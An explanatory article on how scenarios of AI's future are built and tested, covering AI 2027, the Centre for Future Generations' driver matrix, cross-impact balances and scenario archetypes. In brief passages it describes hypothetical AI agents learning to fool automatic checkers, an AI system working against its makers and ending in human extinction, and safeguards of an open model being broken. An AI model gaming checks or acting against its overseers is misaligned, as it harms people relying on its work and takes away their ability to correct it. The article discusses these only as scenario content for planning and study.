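# Building and testing scenarios of the future of AI

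## What a scenario is and how it differs from a forecast

A scenario is an internally consistent account of one way the future could unfold from the present. Planners write scenarios to prepare for several futures at once, and the method has a long history in military strategy, the oil business and climate research. A scenario about artificial intelligence (AI) might start from the chatbots and coding tools of 2025, suppose that developers run short of good training data in 2026, and trace the effects on investment, jobs and diplomacy until 2029. The writer need not think a scenario is likely. It usually only has to be plausible, meaning that it could happen given what people know now.

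A forecast gives the probability that a defined outcome will happen by a given date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, contains a typical example. The median AI expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Because the forecast specifies the task, the success rate and the date, anyone can check in 2030 whether the outcome happened.

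A forecast estimates how likely an event is by a given date. A scenario describes what would follow if events went a certain way, and what people would do about it. A minister who hears that a development has a 50% chance of happening by 2030 learns how seriously to take it, but not what would happen to graduate hiring, which firms would own the AI systems, or whether her department could react in time. A scenario can work through all of these questions without giving her any idea of the odds, though people have long disagreed about whether it should also include a probability.

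Some work combines scenarios with forecasts. *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to predict how each of several hypothetical developments, if it happened, would affect the pace of progress and society. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, similarly recommends using scenarios to find the questions worth forecasting. In its view, a strategy will usually work in some scenarios and fail in others, so the planner needs a forecast of which group is likelier.

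### Where the method came from

Most histories credit the method to Herman Kahn, a physicist turned nuclear strategist who worked in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that served the US military. Kahn studied how a war between two nuclear powers might unfold. No such war had been fought, so he had no past cases to learn from. He and his colleagues took the word "scenario" from film and theatre, where it means a brief sketch of a plot. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. They defined scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events, constructed to focus attention on "causal processes and decision-points", meaning why one event leads to the next and when somebody could choose differently.

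Kahn and Wiener's case for the method appears in the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*. They argued that scenarios force analysts to deal with details they could skip in an abstract discussion, and can serve as artificial case histories where real ones are scarce. They conceded that a scenario may be of little or no help with the possibilities it leaves out. Some critics thought scenarios were so far from reality as to be dangerous, and Kahn and Wiener replied that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device". They valued plausibility highly but warned against considering only the most plausible cases, since events regularly occur that observers would have dismissed beforehand. Their argument is a fair defence of scenarios as an aid to thinking, but it does not defend authors who offer scenarios as predictions, as some AI authors do.

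According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2009), the meaning of "scenario" changed in the 1970s through the work of Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at Shell, the oil company whose scenarios made the method famous in business. They used the word for an alternative future state, whatever the steps that led there. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) sets out a narrower sense, in which only stories about alternative futures count. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) reports that scholars in the field admit to being confused about the definition. The best-known AI scenarios are closer to Kahn's original sense because they describe a dated sequence of events. Readers can test such a sequence by comparing it with the news as it goes along, whereas they can't check a description of 2040 alone until 2040.

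### The parts of a scenario

Scenarios often come in a scenario set, a small group that one exercise produces for readers to use together. An example is *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025), whose scenarios appear online in *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. The Centre wrote five scenarios for policymakers, each with two endings. They range from a new "AI winter", in which funding and interest collapse, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. The Centre describes the scenarios as "not predictive" and attaches no probabilities to them. It chose them partly for their variety, so that officials could test a policy against very different futures and see where it fails.

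A driver is an uncertain factor whose value distinguishes one scenario from another. Two drivers account for most of the differences between the Centre's scenarios. The first is whether automated research brings rapid progress towards fully autonomous, general-purpose systems or progress levels off and leaves narrower tools. The second is whether a single dominant actor controls advanced AI or many competitors share it. In the scenario "Big AI", a few companies deploy capable AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf) and increase their control of the market.

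The set's slow scenario, "Plateau", illustrates the remaining parts. Its narrative, a dated account of events and their causes, opens in mid-2025. Models get better at mathematics and coding but still make elementary mistakes about the physical world. Good training data runs short. Companies turn to training agents by trial and error against automatic checkers, and the agents learn to fool the checkers instead of mastering the tasks. Meanwhile, a trade war and a weak economy scare off investors. Early in 2027, the leading developer, a fictional firm called FrontierAI, stakes everything on one last training run with five times the computing power of any public model.

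That run is the branch point, the event or decision where two scenarios diverge. Everything before it is the shared opening, the events that both scenarios have in common. In the ending "A bright winter", the new system is only slightly better. AI shares crash, but cheap and useful tools keep spreading, and by 2029 most people regard AI as ordinary equipment. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. Four months later a rival releases a comparable model whose parameters anyone can download, and by December 2027 a research collective has broken its safeguards against misuse. A wave of automated hacking follows, then emergency cyber-defence bodies and laws against publishing large models.

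An archetype is a type of future that recurs across many scenarios. "Plateau", at least in its first ending, belongs to the stagnation archetype. So does the economist Anton Korinek's "business as usual" scenario, which he presented alongside two others in which human-level AI arrives in about five or about twenty years. The two stagnation scenarios need not share any company, date or cause.

### Three purposes

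Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenarios by what their user wants to know. Predictive scenarios respond to the question of what will happen, explorative (or exploratory) ones to what can happen, and normative ones to how somebody could reach a chosen target. Each type has two variants, which FoAM's *Scenario methods* lists:

- Predictive work is either a forecast of the expected course or a "what if" study of one assumed event.
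- Exploratory work looks either at external forces beyond the user's control or at the results of the user's own strategies.
- Normative work seeks a route to the target that preserves existing structures or one that transforms them.

Börjeson and colleagues count predictions as one type of scenario because many practitioners use the word that way. They acknowledge that Kahn and Wiener would not have called a prediction a scenario.

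*Advanced AI: Possible Futures* is exploratory, while the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), subtitled "Plan A", is normative. The project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Its goal is for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at every kind of thinking, to arrive safely. In the scenario, the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project considers this path plausible enough to aim for, but does not claim that governments will take it.

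*AI 2027* (April 2025), an earlier and more famous work by the same team, is predictive. Published by the AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, it follows one detailed trajectory. It begins in mid-2025 with AI agents that are impressive in demonstrations but do ordinary jobs badly. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on systems that speed up AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help. China nationalises its AI research in mid-2026. By January 2027 OpenBrain's newest system can triple the pace of algorithmic progress, and over that year the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. In the autumn a small committee must decide whether to keep relying on a system that appears to be working against its makers. *AI 2027* then has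 a "race" ending, in which the company continues, and a "slowdown" ending, in which it reins the system in. The interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes the first outcome as human extinction and the second as an irreversible concentration of power.

*AI 2027* presents its scenario as a best guess and names predictive accuracy as its goal. It treats the part up to the end of 2026, which relies on extrapolated trends, as much better grounded than the rest. The writers thought the leap of 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. 2027 was also their mode, or single most likely year, for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the board. Their medians, the years by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. This can happen when a forecast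 leaves open a long tail of late dates, which pulls the median past the mode. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. He thought specific hypotheses were worth writing out even when a particular one is unlikely.

The second ending makes *AI 2027* even harder to classify. The team finished the race ending first, without aiming for a particular outcome, and then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful result from roughly the same premises. So the main line of *AI 2027* is a prediction, while the slowdown ending is closer to an exploration of what could happen. Summaries tend to leave out this distinction. Semafor (2026), for example, described the work as a gloomy prediction that humanity does not survive if AI progress continues unchecked,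 which covers only the race ending.

### Why AI invites scenarios

Scenario writing has become much more common in research on computing. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) found an average of two relevant papers a year in one large digital library from 2015 to 2020, compared with fifteen in 2024. AI was the main subject of 21 of the 59 papers in the review, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later.

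Scenarios are attractive partly because AI forecasters lack past cases to work from. A forecaster normally starts from a base rate, which is how often something happened in a class of similar situations. Convergence Analysis points out that many of the largest questions about AI, such as whether humanity will come safely through the arrival of transformative AI, have no clear reference class. *AI 2027* describes its task as like predicting the course of a third world war, but even further removed from past experience. Kahn faced the same problem in the 1950s, and his remedy was to write artificial case histories. An invented case can show how events might connect, but it adds no evidence about how often they do, so a scenario writer knows no more about the odds than a forecaster without a base rate.

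The other part is wide disagreement among experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming this happens before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would therefore put the probability of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

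The AI Futures Project forecasts much earlier dates. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The team's dates were slightly earlier again in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August. A third forecaster on the team, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

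The gap between 2028 and 2050 overstates the disagreement. An automated coder replaces one occupation, while the panel's AGI outperforms strong professionals in all the non-physical ones, so anyone should expect the coder first. The project's August figures also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Even so, a large gap remains. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence, a higher bar than the panel's AGI, arrives in 2030 unless governments step in. That date is a premise of a story, not anyone's stated median, but the team evidently finds it credible, and it is twenty years before the panel's midpoint.

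The panel's members also disagree with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and the other half from differences between people. More discussion may not reduce this disagreement much. In an earlier tournament on existential risks, which Convergence Analysis cites, superforecasters and specialists argued for months and exchanged thousands of forecasts without converging on the questions about AI.

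In the 2026 survey, experts predicted how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from a baseline of 1.5. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This result suggests that the experts were too cautious about 2026. It is much weaker evidence that a forecast of 2050 is too late, since AI could progress quickly on coding tasks and still lag far behind in other occupations. A government that has to settle its training budgets and computing contracts now cannot wait for the two camps to agree, and a plan that suits 2028 may be a poor one for 2050. It can at least write out both futures and check which of its decisions would work in each.

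## From uncertain drivers to a small set of scenarios

A team building a scenario set usually begins with a focal question, the decision or worry it wants the set to address. It lists the drivers that could affect the answer, selects a few, combines their possible values, removes the combinations that contradict themselves, and groups the rest until there are few enough to read. Each step discards some futures for a different reason.

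The focal question limits which drivers need to be considered. In *Polyscene*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) ask how trouble on a sea route could affect a European manufacturer whose parts come from Asia through the Suez Canal. Three drivers cover that question: whether the canal is closed, whether container ships have diverted, and whether the factory has stopped a production line. The Centre for Future Generations, whose scenarios cover all of advanced AI, started with 25 drivers. A narrow question keeps the list short but may miss whatever the manufacturer did not think to ask about. A broad question soon produces more combinations than anyone could read, because each extra yes-or-no driver doubles their number.

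### Two axes

Participants in many workshops avoid the problem by keeping only the two drivers they consider most uncertain. They draw these as crossed axes and write one scenario for each quarter of the diagram. For example, if the axes are the pace of AI progress and the number of leading developers, the four scenarios are rapid progress with one leading developer, rapid progress with many, a plateau with one, and a plateau with many. The method needs no software, and everyone in the room can see why the four scenarios differ.

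A grid with two drivers as its axes leaves out every other driver. The writer of the "rapid progress among many" scenario still has to decide whether governments have signed a treaty, whether anyone can download the strongest models, and whether developers can keep their systems under control. She will pick an answer to each, often without noticing. If a team had nine yes-or-no drivers and used two as axes, each quarter of the grid would contain 2⁷ = 128 combinations of the other seven, and its scenario would show readers only one.

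The axes may also influence each other. If rapid progress tends to produce a dominant developer, the quarter with rapid progress and many competitors is much less plausible than its neighbours, but the diagram gives all four the same space. Teams sometimes respond by dropping quarters. In a simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise, Abdelwahed and colleagues cross two drivers, whether the oil producers' cartel holds together and whether war breaks out in the Middle East. They develop two of the four outcomes and drop the others as less insightful. One of those dropped, a united cartel in a peaceful region, is the future that Shell's planners had treated as the surprise-free projection.

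Some methods produce many scenarios instead of a small set. According to *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019), a paper on routes to advanced AI, traditional methods typically produce two to eight scenarios, while scenario network mapping produces 30 to 50. About 20 people spend several days producing clusters of scenarios and linking them by cause and effect. Practitioners usually care more about the shape of the network than about any one scenario. The network suits researchers who want to understand how technologies depend on each other, but it would be of little use to a minister who has only an hour to study it.

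### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis keeps more drivers and lists every combination of their values before discarding any. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) describes three steps. First, the team defines the problem as precisely as it can and breaks it into drivers. Next, it builds a matrix of the drivers' possible values. Each scenario takes one value for each driver. Finally, the team checks the values against each other and removes combinations with incompatible values.

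Their scenarios described Earth a thousand years from now, as a guide to the traces of technology that astronomers might look for on other planets. One of their matrices has three drivers: the economy has either overcome scarcity or not, society is either hierarchical or distributed, and political rule is by one, few, all or none. That gives 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations, few enough to judge one at a time. A team can manage larger matrices only because it can judge pairs of values. When all the drivers are yes-or-no, ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the combinations.

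The removal step can implicitly introduce judgments about probability. Haqq-Misra and colleagues' consistency check removes scenarios with "self-contradictory, impossible, or unlikely qualities", although they stress that their ten final scenarios express no view about likelihood. Calling a future unlikely is a rough forecast that depends on who is judging, whereas a contradiction can be shown to anyone who accepts the definitions.

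### The Centre's nine drivers

The Centre for Future Generations published enough detail about its method for others to check it. It chose 25 candidate drivers, which it calls parameters, because it judged that a change in any of them could alter major decisions, such as where billions in AI investment go or what an international agreement contains.

A second filter, causal independence, cut the list to nine. The Centre wanted drivers in the middle of the causal chain, each adding something the others did not. It excluded a public backlash, a global recession and a Chinese move on Taiwan as upstream, because they matter mainly through their effects on other drivers. It excluded mass job losses as downstream, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become. This keeps the list short, but the nine drivers don't capture some differences between futures. For example, two countries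 with equally capable AI could have very different unemployment because of their labour laws.

| Driver | The answer is "yes" when |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI agents reliably complete well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI research | AI agents can make the whole of AI research and development at least three times faster |
| Guardrails | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools suffice to prevent large-scale misuse |
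| Scalable alignment | Developers have a method that gives AI systems their goals even where humans can no longer provide accurate feedback |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open weights | Anyone can obtain the parameters of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations |
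| US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched projects of over $10 billion to beat the other to a decisive advantage |
| Multilateral agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have bound themselves to restrict the most advanced development |

Nine yes-or-no drivers give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, but reducing each driver to yes or no discards a lot of information. If the threshold for one driver is a threefold speedup in research, AI that makes research 2.9 times faster gets the same value as AI that does not help at all, and a threefold speedup gets the same value as a hundredfold one. The combinations also leave out dates and order, so they don't distinguish a treaty signed before an arms race from one signed after it.

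The Centre then worked through pairs and triplets of values, looking for combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It lists four exclusions:

- **No automated research and no scalable alignment.** Without automated research, AI is less likely to become highly capable and autonomous, so alignment matters less.
- **A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, with no multilateral agreement.** Companies lead AI development, and the Centre assumes that the two conditions cannot both hold without an agreement.
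- **Powerful open weights without large-scale misuse.** The Centre considered the misuse cases more useful to policymakers.
- **A US–China arms race without automated research.** Governments would probably not treat AI as such a high security priority without the rapid gains that automated research brings.

The rules leave 2 × 3 × 7 × 5 = 210 combinations. No rule involves useful agents, so both values remain. The rules exclude one of the four combinations of guardrails and open weights, leaving three, and one of the eight combinations of the front-runner, the US lead and the agreement, leaving seven. The remaining drivers are automated research, alignment and rivalry. With automated research, all four combinations of the other two remain. Without it, only the combination with alignment solved and no arms race remains, which makes five in total for these three drivers.

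Two of the rules have problems in their details. The Centre defines a narrow US lead as less than a year, but its explanation of the front-runner rule describes one as at least a year. Under that description, there could be both a clear American front-runner and a narrow US lead, so the rule would have no contradiction to exclude. Under the original definition, the two conditions contradict each other only if the front-runner is American. If a Chinese company were a year ahead of everyone, it would be a clear front-runner and the US lead would still be less than a year.

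The wording and the coding of the open-weights rule disagree as well. The wording excludes powerful open models without large-scale misuse, while the code excludes open weights = 1 with guardrails = 0. But guardrails = 0 means that safeguards are too weak to prevent large-scale misuse, so the code removes the cases the Centre wanted to keep. It would even rule out "Decentralised mayhem", the Centre's own story of a misused open model. Most likely the wording is right and the 0 should be a 1. Even then, the code would match the wording only loosely, because the guardrails driver covers closed models and biological design tools, and covers little of what people do with open models. The total is 210 combinations on either reading, but 70 of them are different.

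The Centre writes that its open-weights rule leaves out the harmless cases "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios. The alignment rule is also based on relevance. The other two rules alone would leave 336 possible combinations. The open-weights and alignment rules remove 126 of these, more than a third.

A set built this way does not cover all the possible futures, even those its own nine drivers could produce. If every scenario with powerful open models also featured mass misuse, that pattern would be a result of the exclusion rule, not evidence about open models. This choice of futures is sensible for officials preparing for emergencies, but bad for a minister deciding whether to ban open models, because she needs the harmless cases to see what benefits a ban would give up.

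Some odd futures also survive the four rules. In 84 of the 210 combinations, AI agents can triple the speed of AI research but can't reliably do routine office tasks of more than five steps. This is possible, since developers might build agents only for coding, but many experts would want an explanation. Read literally, the alignment rule also has the strange result that alignment is solved in every surviving future without automated research. The Centre probably meant that whether alignment is solved hardly matters in those futures, so one version of each was enough.

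The Centre used judgement to narrow the survivors to a readable set. It picked situations it considered essential and asked whether changing another driver would alter what policymakers should do. One such situation combined automated research, a slim American lead and no treaty. If adding open models to it made no real difference, the Centre merged that variant into another scenario. This produced about ten main narratives, roughly the number the Centre had expected, because it did not want to overwhelm its readers.

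Twenty experts with no direct industry affiliations then reviewed the drafts. The Centre had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but reviewers suggested that it might settle into a long standoff, so the Centre gave that scenario two endings. After Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive open models, the Centre added an ending with a more dispersed AI industry. These revisions are reasonable, but they did not come from the matrix. The Centre does not claim that its procedure is universally replicable, and another team could start from the same 210 combinations and end with a different set of ten scenarios.

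### Letting a survey do the grouping

*Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses morphological analysis on a much larger scale. Its model has 14 drivers with a total of 47 values, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. That is too many to review one by one, but the values form only about a thousand pairs. The team surveyed experts from the public and private sectors on likelihood and impact, and reduced the combinations to four scenarios.

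According to the call for participants, *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, the experts rated single elements of possible scenarios and never saw a complete one. For example, one dimension in Kilian's survey sheet is how capable and general future AI will be, and one of its values is "approximately as capable & general as current systems". Participants rated how plausible each value was and how much it would affect society, technical safety and security. The ratings then went into the model, which compared, combined and clustered the elements. The companion article *AI Alternative Futures* notes that morphological analysis normally structures the possibilities without regard to risk or likelihood, whereas this version places them on scales of both.

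The approach might reveal a combination nobody had thought of, which was one of the project's stated aims. The grouping also depends less on what one small team finds interesting. Anyone who disagrees with a rating can change it and see whether the clusters change.

But the resulting scenarios summarise expert opinion. Kilian and colleagues' respondents expressed more uncertainty about powerful AI agents, confidence in environments with many agents and more concern about alignment failures. If the respondents share a mistake, the scenarios will contain it too, and considering 15 million combinations will not remove it. Expert opinion also dates quickly, and the first version of the paper appeared in early November 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT.

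Rating elements one at a time also loses information. An expert may think a sudden jump in AI capabilities is unlikely in general but quite likely if researchers discover a new kind of algorithm. Separate ratings for the jump and the algorithm do not record that connection. A cluster could therefore combine two elements that each scored highly, even though none of the experts would expect them together.

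### Cross-impact balances

Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, deals directly with how drivers affect each other. Experts fill in a matrix with estimates of how strongly each value of one driver promotes or hinders each value of another, commonly on a scale from −3 to +3. In morphological analysis, by contrast, the question is whether two values can coexist.

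To test a combination, the analyst calculates an impact sum for each possible value of every driver. The impact sum is the total influence on that value from the values chosen for the other drivers. The combination is consistent if each driver's chosen value has the highest impact sum of that driver's possible values, or ties for the highest.

This small example uses made-up numbers to show the arithmetic. In it, AI progress is fast or slow, the market has few firms or many, and rules are strict or light. Fast progress favours a few firms that can afford huge training runs, and worries legislators. A few rich firms lobby successfully for light rules. Strict rules slow progress and drive out small competitors. Each number below is the pressure that the value on the left puts on the value at the top. The opposite value gets the same number with the sign reversed, so +2 for few firms means −2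 for many.

| Chosen value | Fast progress | Few firms | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | | +2 | +1 |
| Slow progress | | −2 | −1 |
| Few firms | +1 | | −2 |
| Many firms | −1 | | +2 |
| Strict rules | −2 | +1 | |
| Light rules | +2 | −1 | |

The combination of fast progress, few firms and light rules is consistent because each chosen value scores higher than its alternative. Fast progress receives +1 from few firms and +2 from light rules, a sum of +3, against −3 for slow progress. Few firms receives +2 from fast progress and −1 from light rules, a sum of +1, against −1 for many firms. Strict rules receives +1 and −2, a sum of −1, so light rules has +1.

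Now make the rules strict and leave the rest alone. Fast progress receives +1 from few firms but −2 from strict rules, so its sum is −1 and slow progress has +1. The combination fails. The full calculation looks like this:

| Combination | Progress | Market | Rules | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, few, light | +3 | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Fast, few, strict | −1 | +3 | −1 | No |
| Fast, many, light | +1 | −1 | −3 | No |
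| Fast, many, strict | −3 | −3 | +3 | No |
| Slow, few, light | −3 | −3 | +3 | No |
| Slow, few, strict | +1 | −1 | −3 | No |
| Slow, many, light | −1 | +3 | −1 | No |
| Slow, many, strict | +3 | +1 | +1 | Yes |

Each figure is the impact sum of the chosen value. The alternative always has the opposite sum, so a combination fails if any of its figures is negative. Only two of the eight combinations pass, although no one ruled out any pair of values as impossible. A morphological check might well have kept the combination of fast progress, many firms and light rules, since nothing prevents them from coexisting. It fails here because the impacts on at least one of those values add up to a negative sum.

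The outcome can depend heavily on a single estimate. Suppose an expert decides that lobbying by a few large firms has no effect on regulation, and changes that influence from −2 to 0. In the fast scenario, the sum for strict rules is now +1 and the sum for light rules is −1, so the combination is no longer consistent. No other combination becomes consistent in its place, which leaves the set without any scenario of fast progress.

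The consistency rule also favours settled worlds. The method discards scenarios in which a country is halfway through a change, because the country is by definition under pressure, even though it may stay in that state for a decade. It also discards scenarios in which a government keeps strict rules despite years of lobbying, though a government might do so. Normative scenarios often depend on that kind of effort, and an analyst who used only the consistent combinations would miss those that do.

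Filling in a matrix takes experts a lot of time, because the number of estimates grows quickly with the number of drivers. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) proposes replacing the human panel with AI-simulated experts, who make the judgements for scenarios of the energy transition. It also adds random shocks to test whether a scenario persists or shifts into another. Users can change the number and specialities of the experts by rewriting a prompt, which could help regions that can't afford a large study. But if all the simulated experts run on the same language model, their agreement may reflect little more than that model's tendencies.

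### Searching for sequences of events

Morphological analysis and cross-impact balances produce end states but don't show how the world reaches them. Abdelwahed and colleagues built Polyscene, a program that looks for the sequence of events. An analyst lists the facts that can change, the events that can change them, and what must be true before each event can happen. She also specifies the starting situation, what each actor wants, and the maximum number of events in a story. The program then searches the permitted sequences.

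It keeps a sequence only if it meets four conditions. It must be:

- **plausible**, so that actors have a reason for what they do and the events connect into one story;
- **consistent**, with no forbidden combination of facts at any point;
- **relevant**, meaning that something the user cares about has changed by the end;
- **challenging**, meaning that the drivers do not all end where the user expected.

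Many sequences lead to the same final values of the drivers, and Polyscene keeps one for each distinct outcome.

The Shell example is small enough to follow by hand. At the start, the oil cartel is united and the region is at peace. War can break out. If it does, the United States can resupply Israel, and a united cartel can respond with an embargo. The cartel can also split, after which the importing economy can grow. With at most three events, the rules allow 14 sequences, counting the one in which nothing happens. Ten fail because they contain a war or a split that leads to nothing further. Two more, including the empty one, are irrelevant because they leave the importer's ability to buy oil unchanged. The remaining two are war followed by resupply and an embargo, and a split followed by growth.

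A fourth event adds another outcome, a divided cartel in a region at war. By design, the program never includes the last of the four possible outcomes, a united cartel at peace, at any budget, because Shell expected it. A planner who wants to know whether a strategy also works when nothing surprising happens will need to add that outcome herself.

The larger demonstration covers six countries, including China, Russia and the United States. It uses 65 types of event, and its drivers are whether each of the 15 pairs of countries is at war, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 conceivable combinations of wars. Starting from 1 January 2021, sequences of up to five events reached eight of these combinations, which the Polyscene team also compared with later history. Sequences of up to four events reached five combinations, up to six reached nine, and up to seven reached eleven.

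Polyscene does not rank futures by likelihood, so a familiar future has no advantage over a strange one. An earlier program, IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor, gives priority to sequences that experts consider more likely, then groups similar ones. The analyst can also rerun Polyscene whenever the starting situation changes, which is rarely practical with a workshop.

The scenarios still depend heavily on what she puts into the model, because an event missing from it can never appear in a scenario. When drought restricted the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across the isthmus by rail, and the program could not produce that response because its shipping model had no railway. Omitting a motive can also exclude a scenario. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that the program would have rejected the embargo story as unmotivated if the model had not included the cartel's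 desire for an embargo. They found conflict easier to model than shipping because political scientists already had a standard catalogue of events between states. Somebody modelling AI would have to make many of these decisions alone, including what must happen before a government nationalises an AI company.

Keeping only one story per outcome hides the other ways that outcome could come about. In one of the program's Suez scenarios, ships divert because of a blockage that the authorities later clear. The actual diversions that began in December 2023 were caused by attacks in the Red Sea and lasted much longer. The final values of the drivers are the same in both cases, but a manufacturer would prepare differently for a stranded ship than for a campaign of missile attacks.

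The five-event budget favours futures that take few steps in the model. A war requires one country to mass its forces and then strike, with a threat beforehand if the two are not already hostile. China is at war in none of the eight outcomes because the model could not reach such a war within five events, not because one was improbable. Dividing mobilisation into two steps could remove other wars from the set as well, even if the analyst's beliefs about the world stayed the same.

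## The recurring types of AI future

Teams that start from different drivers often produce the same recurring types of future, called archetypes. Archetypes let readers compare scenario sets whose details have little in common, and notice which kinds of future a set leaves out.

Researchers find archetypes either by starting from a theory of how systems change and working out the forms that change can take, or by collecting many existing scenarios and sorting them into groups. In practice the two methods overlap.

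### Four futures for any subject

The best-known archetypes come from Jim Dator of the University of Hawaii. Dator (2009), in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, explains how he found them. He began by assuming that good data would reveal one true future. Instead he kept meeting predictions that contradicted each other but made sense if he accepted their premises. He started collecting images of the future from company plans, laws, political statements, science fiction, opinion polls and the last chapters of books, and decided that nearly all of them belonged in one of four piles:

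- continued growth, in which the economy and technology keep expanding, as almost every government officially expects
- collapse, in which society dies out or falls to a lower level of development, whether through war, environmental damage, a meteor or a failure of will
- discipline, in which people organise their lives around values they consider more important than growth, or accept limits because growth cannot last
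- transformation, in which technology turns human life into something fundamentally new

The four types therefore began as a sorting exercise. Dator then used them as a template, asking what each would mean for a particular town, company or profession.

Dator requires a set of scenarios built from the template to include at least one future of each type, though it can have more. His five scenarios for space exploration include two growth futures, one dominated by the United States and the other by global corporations. High, medium and low versions of the same trend do not count as separate types, because the four types are supposed to rest on different ideas of how the world works. He treats no type as the best or worst case. Participants in his workshops have to accept whichever future they get and work out how to live well in it, even if it is a collapse. Dator also asserts that all four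 types are equally probable in the long run, but he gives no argument for this, and sorting futures into four types does not show that each is equally likely.

In 2009, Dator associated AI mainly with one type of future, transformation, and listed it with genetic engineering and space settlement as a force behind it. In his transformed future for space, artificially intelligent beings do almost all the work. People who write AI scenarios now put capable AI into every one. If all the scenarios in a set ended with machines doing most of the work, Dator would probably call them variants of a single type.

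The futurist Andy Hines credits Dator with the concept and says his own main change was to turn the four stories into patterns that fit any topic. *Mapping Archetype Scenarios across the Three Horizons* (Hines, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) treats a topic as a system, meaning "the current way of doing things". In the baseline, the system carries on. In a collapse, it gets stuck in dysfunction. In a new equilibrium, compromises save it, as when governments bailed out banks in the Great Recession. In a transformation, nothing can save it, and a system with different rules replaces it.

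Two of these types differ from Dator's more than their names suggest. His collapse can mean extinction, while Hines and colleagues count a recession as collapse. More importantly, they replace discipline with new equilibrium. In a disciplined future, people turn away from growth because they value something else, as in a religious movement that refuses to let machines teach children. In a new equilibrium, the existing order gives up as little as it can to survive, as in a licensing scheme that keeps AI companies in business after a scandal.

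The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) teaches the newer version to its planners. They choose six to eight drivers and ask how each would turn out in each archetype. This reverses the methods of the previous section, in which the types of future emerge from the drivers. In UNDP's example, the drivers are migration to cities, the adoption of technology, resilience to climate change and new forms of government. In the collapse, migrants overwhelm the cities and governments fail to respond. In the new equilibrium, governments impose strict migration rules that limit freedom and innovation.

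A group that starts from the archetypes can't quietly drop an unpleasant one. Dator reports that for most of his career, people did not want to consider the collapse of their own organisation or community, and that even some futurists who used similar types left it out. The disadvantage is that planners decide the shape of each future before they look at the drivers. They may also make a future entirely good or entirely bad. UNDP's transformation consists of resilient, fair, well-run cities and has no drawbacks, so a team that copied it would learn nothing about how a transformation might go wrong.

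### Sorting existing scenarios

Published scenarios seem to be much less varied than their number implies. *Scenario Archetypes* (Hunt, Lombardi and colleagues, 2012) identified more than 450 scenarios published between 1997 and 2011 and sorted over 160 of them by their narratives, using a structure that earlier researchers had proposed. Researchers who compared about ten years of global environmental assessments found that many of them were based on a limited number of scenario families.

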